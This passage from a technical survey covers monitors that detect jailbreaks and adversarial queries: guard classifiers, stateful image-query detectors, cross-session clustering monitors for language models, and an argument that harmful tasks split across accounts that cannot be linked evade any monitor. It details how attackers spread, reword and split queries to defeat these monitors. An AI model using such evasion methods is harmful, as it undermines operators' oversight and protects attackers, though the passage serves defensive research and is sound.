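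The researchers then gave the guard the original, undisguised requests. It blocked 98 out of 100, and its share rose to 99%. Attack success was 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the guard read the disguised text. No deployed guard would have the original request, but jailbreak benchmark files often store it beside the text that the attacker sends, so a researcher could easily give a defence the wrong one. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found no published result by others that clearly contained this mistake.

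Their controls with blank and unrelated images exposed a similar problem in ECSO, a defence that uses the target model to check its own answer. If the model judges its answer harmful, ECSO has it describe the image and answer again from the description alone. Without an image, the defence does nothing. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attacks disguised as programming tasks succeeded 69% of the time without ECSO and 68% with it. Attaching an unrelated image reduced the success rate with ECSO to 5%.

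The picture contained nothing about the request, so ECSO could not have detected anything harmful in it. Attaching an image merely switched the defence on. A plain white image had a similar effect, reducing attack success from 56% to 16% in one comparison, while the unrelated picture reduced it from 60% to 25%.

Even this benefit came mostly from the test set-up, in which the later steps of ECSO received the original request. When they received only the disguised text, the 63-point drop on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank to 3 points, which was not statistically significant. In further tests on the two open models, most of the effect, where it was large, came from the last step. It arose because the model was answering the undisguised request, which the attacker had never sent, and not because ECSO was detecting the attack any better.

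A service can be safe even if the guard's share is low, since the target model may refuse enough inputs by itself. A guard that blocks everything would have a share of 100%, so a high share does not prove that a guard is good.

### What laboratories publish about their own classifiers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a deployed monitor called a "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model trained to reason about the intent of a request and content policy. It checks all text and images that a user supplies to the image generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Other checks refuse some requests before they reach the generator. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index also lists a model card for a separate classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

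OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With one version of the generator, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. The system therefore stopped about 95% of the prompts that did not lead to a safe picture. With the previous generator, Images 2.0, it stopped about 93%, but the difference in forbidden pictures shown was not statistically significant.

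These results are for all the safeguards together, so they do not show how much the multimodal monitor contributes. The card gives no false-positive rate on ordinary requests. It also covers only image generation, where the harm is a forbidden picture, not chatbots that answer questions about a user's photograph.

Anthropic's published figures come from classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to a less capable model. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic does not say how many more. The 99% figure is for a technique the classifier was trained to block, so it is not an estimate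 of how well the classifier would block new ones.

The biology classifier changed in the opposite direction in August. By Anthropic's measurement, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. The drop was large partly because Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no detection rate. Neither announcement mentions images, so the figures do not show whether the classifiers catch harmful requests drawn in a picture.

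## Monitoring query sequences sent to image classifiers

The detectors described so far judge each input mostly on its own. But someone attacking an online service may have to send thousands of images before one works, and the sequence can reveal the attack even if no single image looks suspicious. Researchers developed monitors for such sequences to protect image classifiers, and all the test results below come from classifiers of that kind.

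### Why attackers send many similar images

An attacker who sees only a classifier's label has to find out by trial and error how each pixel affects the output. One common method starts with an image that gets the label the attacker wants, such as a photograph of a dog. The attacker changes it in small steps towards a photograph of a cat, while making sure the classifier still labels it "dog". To choose each step, the attacker submits many slightly different copies of the current image and notes which ones change the label. The differences have to be small because the copies are meant to show how the classifier behaves around the current image.

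Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran two black-box attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, which needed about 14,700 and 325,000 queries for each adversarial image. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that consecutive queries in attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

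An attacker can evade query monitoring by preparing the image on a different model and submitting only the finished version, so Chen and colleagues suggest combining monitoring with adversarial training. In their test, adversarial training cut one such attack's success rate from 59% to 16% and another's from 74% to 14%, but it also raised the classifier's error rate on normal images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

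### What makes a monitor stateful

A stateful monitor uses earlier queries as well as the current one. Let $x_t$ be the query at step $t$, $y_t$ the classifier's output and $S_{t-1}$ the information stored from earlier steps. The monitor consists of a decision rule and an update rule:

$$\text{flag } x_t \text{ if } s(x_t, S_{t-1}) > \tau, \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t, y_t).$$

A detector that judges each image separately is the special case in which the score $s$ does not depend on the stored state. The update rule $U$ determines what the monitor keeps, such as compact summaries of past images or past outputs, and when it deletes them. An operator can keep a separate state for each account or one state for all accounts.

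### The 2019 detector

Chen and colleagues keep a separate history for each account. Their monitor handles a new image as follows:

1. A neural network, the similarity encoder, converts the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The monitor finds the 50 most similar lists in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor flags the query. The operator then cancels the account, either at once or after a random delay that makes it harder to tell which query triggered the alarm.
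4. Otherwise the new list joins the history.

With $E(x_t)$ for the new list and $e_1, \dots, e_{50}$ for its nearest neighbours, the average is

$$\bar{d}(x_t) = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{j=1}^{50} \| E(x_t) - e_j \|_2 .$$

Ordinary pixel distance would be a poor choice here because harmless-looking changes can make it large. Adding 0.05 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a slight brightening, moves it by 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77. The encoder therefore learns from pairs of images. Training pulls together an image $x_i$ and an altered copy $x_p$ that has been rotated, shifted or brightened, for example, and pushes apart two different images $x_j$ and $x_n$:

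$$L = \|E(x_i) - E(x_p)\|_2^2 + \max\left(0,\; 10 - \|E(x_j) - E(x_n)\|_2^2\right).$$

Two different images at a distance of 2 add 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss. Once they are more than about 3.2 apart, they add nothing.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. The threshold that meets this target rises quickly with the number of neighbours up to about 50, then levels off. They chose 50 because a higher threshold forces attackers to spread their queries further apart.

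Both attacks succeeded every time, but they triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections per adversarial image, so an attacker would need about that many accounts. These counts are close to the maximum possible, because a new account doesn't have 50 earlier queries to compare with until its 51st query, and 14,720 queries divided by 51 is about 289.

Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to evade their own monitor. The most effective one succeeded 76% of the time but still triggered 97 detections on average. The monitor would have detected it only 12 times if it had used pixel distance instead of the encoder. They estimated that avoiding detection on a single account would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500, at the prices Google then charged for image classification.

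These results apply to services that return only a label. When the classifier also returned probabilities, one of the attacks got past the monitor.

### Blacklight

The 2019 detector relies on new accounts being expensive. Li, Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers can get as many as they want, so Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts. It stores a fingerprint of each image:

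1. Sort every pixel value into a bin 50 levels wide, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Write the bins out in one long row and slide a window along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows of 20 values.
3. Apply a one-way hash function with a secret ingredient to each window. Identical windows give identical hashes, while any difference gives an unrelated one.
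4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
5. Flag the image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one stored image.

A row of six values and windows of three are enough to show the matching:

| | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 120, 48, 200, 131, 75, 10 | 124, 51, 203, 135, 72, 12 |
| Bins | 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| Windows | 204, 042, 421, 210 | 214, 142, 421, 210 |

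All six values have changed, but only the second has crossed into another bin. Two of the four windows still match. Suppose 20 widely separated values change bins in a full CIFAR-10 image. Each affects at most 20 windows, so at most 400 of the 3,053 change. On average, about 42 of the 50 stored hashes should still match, well above the threshold of 25. Two unrelated photographs usually share hardly any hashes.

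Blacklight rejects the flagged query and leaves the account open. A false alarm therefore costs an honest user one answer, and an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues compared the two monitors on CIFAR-10, with attackers who continued after each detection for up to 100,000 queries:

| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, 2019 detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
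|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, attacker sees probabilities | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, attacker sees labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison puts the 2019 detector at a disadvantage because the detector clears its history after each detection and then needs 50 new queries, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. That rate is enough if the attacker loses an account with each detection, but not if the operator only rejects the flagged query.

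Blacklight also detected every attack on MNIST, ImageNet and a collection of traffic signs, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. It usually needed two to seven queries to detect an attack, but 19 to 48 for the Boundary attack.

The monitors differ in storage and speed as well:

| | 2019 detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each query | 256 numbers, 512 bytes | 50 hashes, up to 1,600 bytes |
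| Earliest possible detection | 51st query from an account | Second query from anyone |
| Search time as the store grows | Rises in proportion | Stays nearly constant |

Blacklight takes about three times as much space, but a million fingerprints still fit in less than 2 gigabytes. It is faster because it looks up hashes directly instead of measuring the distance to every stored image. It checks a query against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds, whereas comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes.

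The operator still has to clear the store periodically, and a patient attacker could wait for that. If the store is cleared daily, the fastest attack tested would take about three years.

Adaptive attackers later defeated several such monitors. In tests reported in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), they succeeded on average 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, a similar monitor.

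### False alarms from near-identical images

Detectors could respond by lowering the similarity threshold for flagging a query, but this risks more false alarms because honest users also send similar images. A security camera may submit almost the same picture every second, and Blacklight cannot distinguish these frames from the small steps of an attack. When Li, Zhang and colleagues submitted the frames of 100 face videos, Blacklight flagged 31.7% of them and PIHA flagged 23.7%.

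Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the conflict between detection and false alarms mathematically. In their simplest model, a monitor rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags an image if the result matches an earlier one. Each ordinary image normally has a rounded version of its own, and a false positive occurs when random variation moves it into another image's place. The attacker adds random noise to an image. If $q$ is the probability that this noise changes the rounded version of an image whose values start exactly on whole numbers, their proof gives

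$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - q\,(1 - \text{FPR}).$$

For an image with a single value and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the value changes by more than 0.5 about 62% of the time, so $q = 0.62$. With an FPR of 1%, the monitor can detect at most 39% of the noisy queries, and accepting an FPR of 10% raises the limit only to 44%. More widely spread queries are harder to detect. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, $q$ falls to 0.32 and the limit at an FPR of 1% rises to 69%.

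Hooda and colleagues also proved a limit for a broad class of similarity measures:

$$\text{TPR} \le P\left( \|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1 - \text{FPR}} \right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's noise, $M$ is the average distance between ordinary images, and $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the most and the least that the measure stretches any distance. The right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets is never smaller than $M$, so the formula rules out very little unless the attacker's noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated images. The noise in the attacks Li, Shan and colleagues measured was far smaller than that.

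The experiments are more informative about real monitors. Hooda and colleagues tried many thresholds for Blacklight and PIHA, in most cases measuring false alarms on a million images. Catching more attacks meant more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attacker's queries spread out. However, widely spread queries also give the attacker a less accurate estimate of which way to change the image, so an operator may be able to tolerate missing some of them.

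### Query Provenance Analysis

Blacklight bases its decision on the single most similar earlier query, while Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) examines how a whole group of queries is related. QPA builds a graph of the queries, linking each new one to the most similar earlier one. A link's strength is the share of hashes the two images have in common. Because very weak links would join unrelated images, QPA leaves out those below a minimum strength, which it sets using the similarities among about 1,000 harmless images.

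Each connected group $G$ gets a score equal to the sum of its link strengths $w_e$:

$$\text{PAS}(G) = \sum_{e \in G} w_e .$$

If an attacker keeps every query's similarity to earlier ones at 0.3, a monitor like Blacklight will miss them all if it flags only similarities above 0.5. QPA instead adds up the similarities within a group of linked queries. A group of 200 queries joined by 199 links of 0.3 scores about 60, while two harmless pictures that happen to have a similarity of 0.3 score only 0.3. QPA uses the sum because an average would give both groups the same score.

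Grubbs's test, a statistical test for outliers, then picks out groups with unusually high scores. A small neural network checks the shape of each of these groups. Attack queries tend to cluster around one image, move a short distance and cluster again, whereas harmless queries connect more haphazardly. Without this second check, the false positive rate in one set of tests rose from zero to an average of 5.3%.

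Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on four sets of images, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. PIHA's averages cover only three of the sets because it does not work on greyscale images:

| | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries flagged | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| FPR in the main test | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| FPR on video frames | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.23% |
| Average queries before detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |

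QPA reacts more slowly because it waits until a group has more than 15 queries. This seldom matters when an attack takes hundreds of queries, but a few attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded within ten.

Blacklight's average hides large differences between attacks. On ImageNet it flagged 98% of queries from NES but only 3% from the Boundary attack. Li, Shan and colleagues had reported 95% for the Boundary attack on the same dataset, but their version aimed for one particular wrong label, while the later test accepted any wrong label. Even a small change in the attacker's goal may therefore greatly affect detection.

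The adaptive attack that usually defeated Blacklight and PIHA succeeded against QPA only 4% of the time on average. However, that attack is designed to exploit monitors that compare queries one pair at a time, so an attack designed for QPA might do better. The results are also weaker evidence of how QPA would handle an unfamiliar attack, because its neural network had trained on examples of the same six basic attacks.

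### Changes in output probabilities over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposed another way to distinguish attacks from camera footage. The method groups similar images using a randomised form of hashing, then examines the probabilities that the classifier gave for them. An operator can do this even if users see only the labels.

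The method takes the label of the first image in a group and follows the probability of that label from one query to the next. Each step in an attack depends on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. For a fixed camera, Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern. They check for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test, whose standard formula is

$$Q = n(n+2) \sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\hat{\rho}_k^2}{n-k},$$

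where $n$ is the number of queries, $h$ is the largest gap considered and $\hat{\rho}_k$ measures how strongly values $k$ steps apart are correlated. The monitor flags a group of at least 15 queries if a value of $Q$ this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

If the probability falls by the same amount at each of 15 queries, the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.8. Using only this correlation, $Q$ is about 11.7. A value this high would occur by chance about 0.06% of the time, so the monitor flags the group. A correlation of 0.1 gives a $Q$ of about 0.18, which is ordinary.

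Lee and colleagues tested groups of 50 queries, with 100 groups of each type:

| Monitor | Attacks flagged, CIFAR-10 | Camera footage flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attacks flagged, ImageNet | Camera footage flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Blacklight, retuned | 53 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| The 2026 method | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Retuning Blacklight to eliminate the false alarms made it miss about half of the attacks. The 2026 method avoided this trade-off here because it uses information that Blacklight does not use. It also flagged none of the groups made by adding random noise to one picture, while Blacklight with its usual settings flagged most of them.

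Fading daylight or an approaching car could make a label's probability drift in much the same way as an attack. In a separate test with mixed traffic, Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera images, which would have removed any gradual trend. The footage in the table is a better test because it was in its original order, but it came from only a few scenes, and more varied footage might produce false alarms.

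No adaptive attack succeeded against the method within 50,000 queries. But on CIFAR-10 the same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, although Li, Zhang and colleagues had reported that they succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. The 2026 test may have used weaker versions of the attacks.

### Attempts that share a goal but few pixels

All these monitors rely on successive queries looking alike. Li, Shan and colleagues say Blacklight works because the attacker has to stay close to an original image. When they raised the limit on changes to the image from 0.05 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, Blacklight still detected every attempt by three of the attacks but only 40% of attempts by the other two. Lowering the match threshold from 25 hashes to 15 raised detection to 95% for one of these two but left it at 40% for the other.

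Semantic changes such as recolouring or rotation could weaken the assumption further. The 2019 encoder might recognise some recoloured or rotated images as related, since it learned to ignore small rotations and changes of brightness. Such changes would probably disrupt Blacklight's exact matching more. Unrestricted attacks can still take many queries. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a figure of under 20,000 queries for the method in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) and hundreds of thousands for an earlier method.

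An attacker who will accept any mistake does not need to search around one image. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about one normal image in 13 wrong. The attacker can submit unrelated photographs until one is misclassified.

Jailbreak attempts can be equally varied. A user might type a harmful request on a white canvas, then draw it as a diagram, then split it between a photograph and a question. These attempts have the same goal, but Blacklight would find few matching hashes and QPA would probably draw no links between them. The 2026 method would have no group to test and no class probability to follow. Harmless screenshots with the same background and lettering might look more alike than the three attacks. To connect such attempts, a monitor would have to group them by meaning, as some monitors for language models do.

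## Monitoring query patterns across sessions and accounts

Monitors for language models are designed to connect requests that share a goal, even when the requests look very different. Almost all published tests use only text, so the results below are for text inputs unless stated otherwise.

### What changes with language models

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why language models are harder to monitor than image classifiers. An attacker can reword a request freely, so the monitor has to judge similarity by meaning. Thousands of honest users may also ask about the same software error on the same day, so the monitor has to judge whether a group of similar queries is harmful. Finally, an attacker can use many accounts, so the monitor's records have to cover all users' queries, as Blacklight's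 did for images.

Language models also give attackers a new reason to spread their queries. An attacker can divide a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, send each to a separate session and combine the answers. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried this with two harmful tasks on nine models. The attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained all the pieces, 26% when the pieces were successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Dividing the task made little difference for at least two of the models.

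One simple response is to give a long-context model all the messages from all sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this on 26 attack scenarios, both in their original form and rewritten to look harmless session by session. The share of attacks detected fell by roughly half in the rewritten version, even though the longest log, at 133,000 tokens, fit within the model's million-token limit. A monitor that passed only the 50 most suspicious fragments to the same model did better on both versions. The test was small and used one family of models, but it suggests that a monitor should select evidence before passing it to a model for judgment.

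### Score, cluster, review

In May 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, introduced a monitor that selects evidence as requests arrive. They designed it for cyberattacks in which one person divides the work among AI agents in different accounts. For each request $x_t$, which includes the conversation so far, the monitor works as follows:

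1. An ordinary monitor, a language model that reads only this conversation, gives it a suspicion score $s_t$ from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers $e_t$.
3. The monitor compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of every existing cluster and picks the most similar, $j^* = \arg\max_j \, e_t \cdot c_j$.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{route}}$, the conversation opens a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster $j^*$, whose centre moves towards it.
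5. The cluster stores the conversation with its score and leaves out exact duplicates.
6. A second language model reviews the request if its own score is high or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions. This model reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the cluster and decides whether to refuse it. All other requests go through.

A cluster has enough evidence when its $k$ highest scores add up to more than a set value and at least $k$ earlier conversations each score above a minimum. Several moderately suspicious conversations can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone.

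In a hypothetical example, five accounts each send one request. A conversation joins a cluster if its similarity is at least 0.75. A request goes to review only if it scores above 0.60 itself, or if three earlier conversations each score at least 0.25 and the cluster's three highest scores add up to more than 1.10.

| Account | Request | Score | Similarity to cluster 1 | Cluster | Three highest scores in cluster 1, added up |
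|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "What locks do pharmacies use on drug cabinets?" | 0.35 | – | Opens 1 | 0.35 |
| B | "Give me a recipe for lentil soup." | 0.01 | 0.00 | Opens 2 | 0.35 |
| C | "What does an electronic cabinet lock do in a power cut?" | 0.40 | 0.96 | Joins 1 | 0.75 |
| D | "When are pharmacies usually empty?" | 0.30 | 0.87 | Joins 1 | 1.05 |
| E | "How fast do guards respond to a pharmacy alarm?" | 0.45 | 0.80 | Joins 1 | 1.20 |

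The similarities come from embeddings with two numbers each. Account A's request is at (1, 0) and C's is at (0.96, 0.28). After C joins cluster 1, the cluster's centre is their average, (0.98, 0.14). D's request is at (0.80, 0.60), so its similarity to that centre is 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.87.

No request reaches 0.60, so an ordinary monitor with that threshold would pass all five. When E's request arrives, the cluster already holds three conversations that score at least 0.25, and the total has passed 1.10. The second model then reads the four pharmacy questions together and may refuse E's, but the service has already answered the other three. The judgement is still hard, because the four questions could also come from four strangers or from a pharmacist fitting out a new shop.

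Brown and colleagues address part of this problem in their instructions to the second model. They tell it to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities. The model must also treat everything in the transcripts as untrusted and never follow instructions it finds there. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the instructions that the policy may block legitimate security work.

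Clustering makes the search faster. Comparing a new request with each of a million stored conversations would take a billion multiplications if each embedding has 1,000 numbers. If the conversations form 5,000 clusters, comparing the request with the cluster centres takes five million.

### Results in simulated traffic

To create the attacks, Brown and colleagues had a weaker open model divide hard cybersecurity exercises among separate GPT-5.2 sessions. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved about 37% when it could delegate disguised pieces. The researchers then mixed the attacks with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations from records of coding agents and web chats. GPT-4.1 mini did all the monitoring.

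| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attacks | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the clusters raised the detection rate by about 11 percentage points at the same false-positive rate. The ordinary monitor had to refuse more than twice as many harmless conversations as the one using clusters to detect 85% of attacks.

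These false-positive rates are still high for a real service. In one mixture of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, an FPR of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the total number of harmful ones. Attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100 on a large service, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of clustering narrows as the amount of harmless traffic becomes very large. They suggest filtering the traffic first, so that attacks make up a larger share of what the monitor examines.

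An attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, even a late one, so the researchers also measured how many harmful steps attackers completed before detection. At the 99th percentile, this was 25.4 steps with clusters and 37.2 with the ordinary monitor. Part of this gap arises because the settings compared had different detection rates, 85.0% with clusters and 68.3% with the ordinary monitor, and a missed attack counts at its full length.

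Clustering added little delay for about 99% of requests. The rest had to wait for the second model.

### Two months of red-teaming

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names, and could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments. This was a much harder test than a fixed set of attacks, and it exposed two weaknesses. Parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor so that it draws evidence from related clusters and shows the second model only the most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.

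The monitor flagged 82% of the 644 sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the second model, and all 29 in which they divided a task within one conversation. It also caught repeated jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues had not expected. People who develop a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it under different user names, so the second model could compare several versions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated in other sessions. Material within the same conversation raised the flagging rate only up to a few thousand tokens.

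In their follow-up study, Sabolić and colleagues reported that a version of this design cut the success rate of one unmodified iterative attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. But they also reported that attacks adapted to this version succeeded up to 100% of the time.

### Recording what each account has obtained

Isak and Dressman designed a detector, Magnet, that judges the answers an account has received instead of the questions it has asked. They argue that an attacker can easily invent an innocent reason for a question, but can't so easily disguise the working product that comes back. Magnet is unrelated to the autoencoder method MagNet.

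Experts first list the components that each type of attack needs. A language model reads the answers in session $j$ and fills in a row $v_j$ of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each component the answers supplied. The account's inventory is

$$V = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \dots \vee v_n,$$

where $\vee$ means that a component counts as present if any session supplied it. Suppose an attack needs four components, and an account's sessions give (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The inventory is (1, 0, 1, 0), or two of the four. Harmless sessions and repeats leave it unchanged. The detector flags the account when the inventory covers a set share of the components for any attack.

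In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet detected 75.0% of attacks. A model that judged each session separately detected only 44.6%, although 96.2% of its flags were correct. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of flags that are correct, was 84.0% for Magnet and 61.0% for the model that judged sessions separately. A third detector, which showed a model the 20 most suspicious messages from all the sessions, had an F1 score of 81.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the inventory added little.

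Magnet covers only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and it assumes the attacker uses only one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by features that are harder to vary between accounts, such as payment methods, devices and IP addresses.

### Linking requests by intent

Clustering is harder than the pharmacy example made it look, because a general-purpose embedding might place the question about power cuts among other questions about electricity, far from the one about opening hours. TwinGate, a monitor that uses no account data, addresses this with an embedding model trained to place the parts of one harmful task close together (Sun, Li and colleagues, *TwinGate*, 2026).

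For a part $i$ of a harmful task, training minimises

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p / T}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j / T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the part's embedding, $P(i)$ is the set of other parts with the same goal, and $T$ is a constant that controls how strongly similarity counts. The sum in the denominator covers everything else in the training batch. Harmless requests appear only there, so training pushes them away from harmful parts without pulling them towards each other. The complete harmful request also belongs to $P(i)$ during training, which gives parts with little in common a shared point to move towards.

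TwinGate also has to handle requests that users repeat innocently. It first uses an ordinary embedding model, not trained for this task, to check whether a new request is nearly identical to an earlier one. If so, TwinGate reuses the earlier verdict. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the trained model finds any earlier request with a sufficiently similar intent.

TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks outside its training data, with a false positive rate (FPR) below 0.2%. A monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests had an FPR above 10%. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds.

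Sun, Li and colleagues also tested TwinGate against attackers with full knowledge of the system. An automated attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 9% of the time against TwinGate, and at most 18% of the time against TwinGate when the researchers adapted the attack.

### Requests that no monitor can tell apart

Some of the same researchers are much less optimistic in a later paper, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026). It considers an attacker whose accounts the service cannot connect.

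Suppose three accounts ask three questions. In one case, a single attacker owns all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three people who never meet. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, the monitor receives the same stream of data and has to respond in the same way:

$$P(\text{block} \mid \text{one attacker}) = P(\text{block} \mid \text{three strangers}).$$

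On such streams, the monitor's true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate, as with random guessing. A better embedding or a stronger second model cannot change this, because both only process data the monitor already has. The two cases differ in who combines the answers, and the combining happens outside the service.

A monitor with a low false-positive rate then provides little protection. If it blocks 1% of these requests at random and an attack needs four answers, the attacker gets all four with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. An attacker who can retry after a block succeeds even more often.

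Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested the argument on 91 harmful tasks with about four parts each. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. The defences included adapted versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor. None of the ten policies could stop the attacks while refusing at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of other traffic. On unfamiliar types of task, attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

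The earlier, better results don't contradict this. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the harmless traffic came from ordinary coding and web use, which probably seldom asked for the same pieces as the attacks, so their monitor could use the subject of a request as evidence. In the August tests, honest users wanted the same things as the attacker, so the subject couldn't distinguish them. Real traffic presumably falls between these two cases and varies by subject.

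The argument also depends on the accounts being impossible to link. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs further evidence or controls, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or limits on how people can use the answers.

Real attackers sometimes leave such links. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for other models. A single prompt could look harmless, but variants of it arrived tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, and in one case also noticed shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. These campaigns were not jailbreaks, and their volume made them easier to notice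 than an attack that needs four answers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned, which shows how easily attackers can obtain accounts.

### Retraining as jailbreaks change

Past traffic can also help keep a detector up to date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are reusable texts that can carry almost any harmful request. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

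Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week. In one version, people labelled each week's prompts. In the other, the current detector labelled them and its successor learned from those labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks detected at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Training | Jailbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |

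The detector could label its own training data because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to label nearly all of each week's prompts correctly. When the first detector had only one week of human-labelled data, retraining on its own labels slightly lowered the share of jailbreaks detected, from 98.0% to 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate, presumably because its early mistakes had become part of the training data.

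The dataset probably makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Piet and colleagues generated 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 texts that they chose from a website according to users' votes, so the same texts recur many times with different requests. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

### Testing whether a suspected jailbreak works again

Retraining on past traffic helps little against an entirely new kind of jailbreak. Piet and colleagues therefore added a method called active monitoring, which tests what a suspected jailbreak does:

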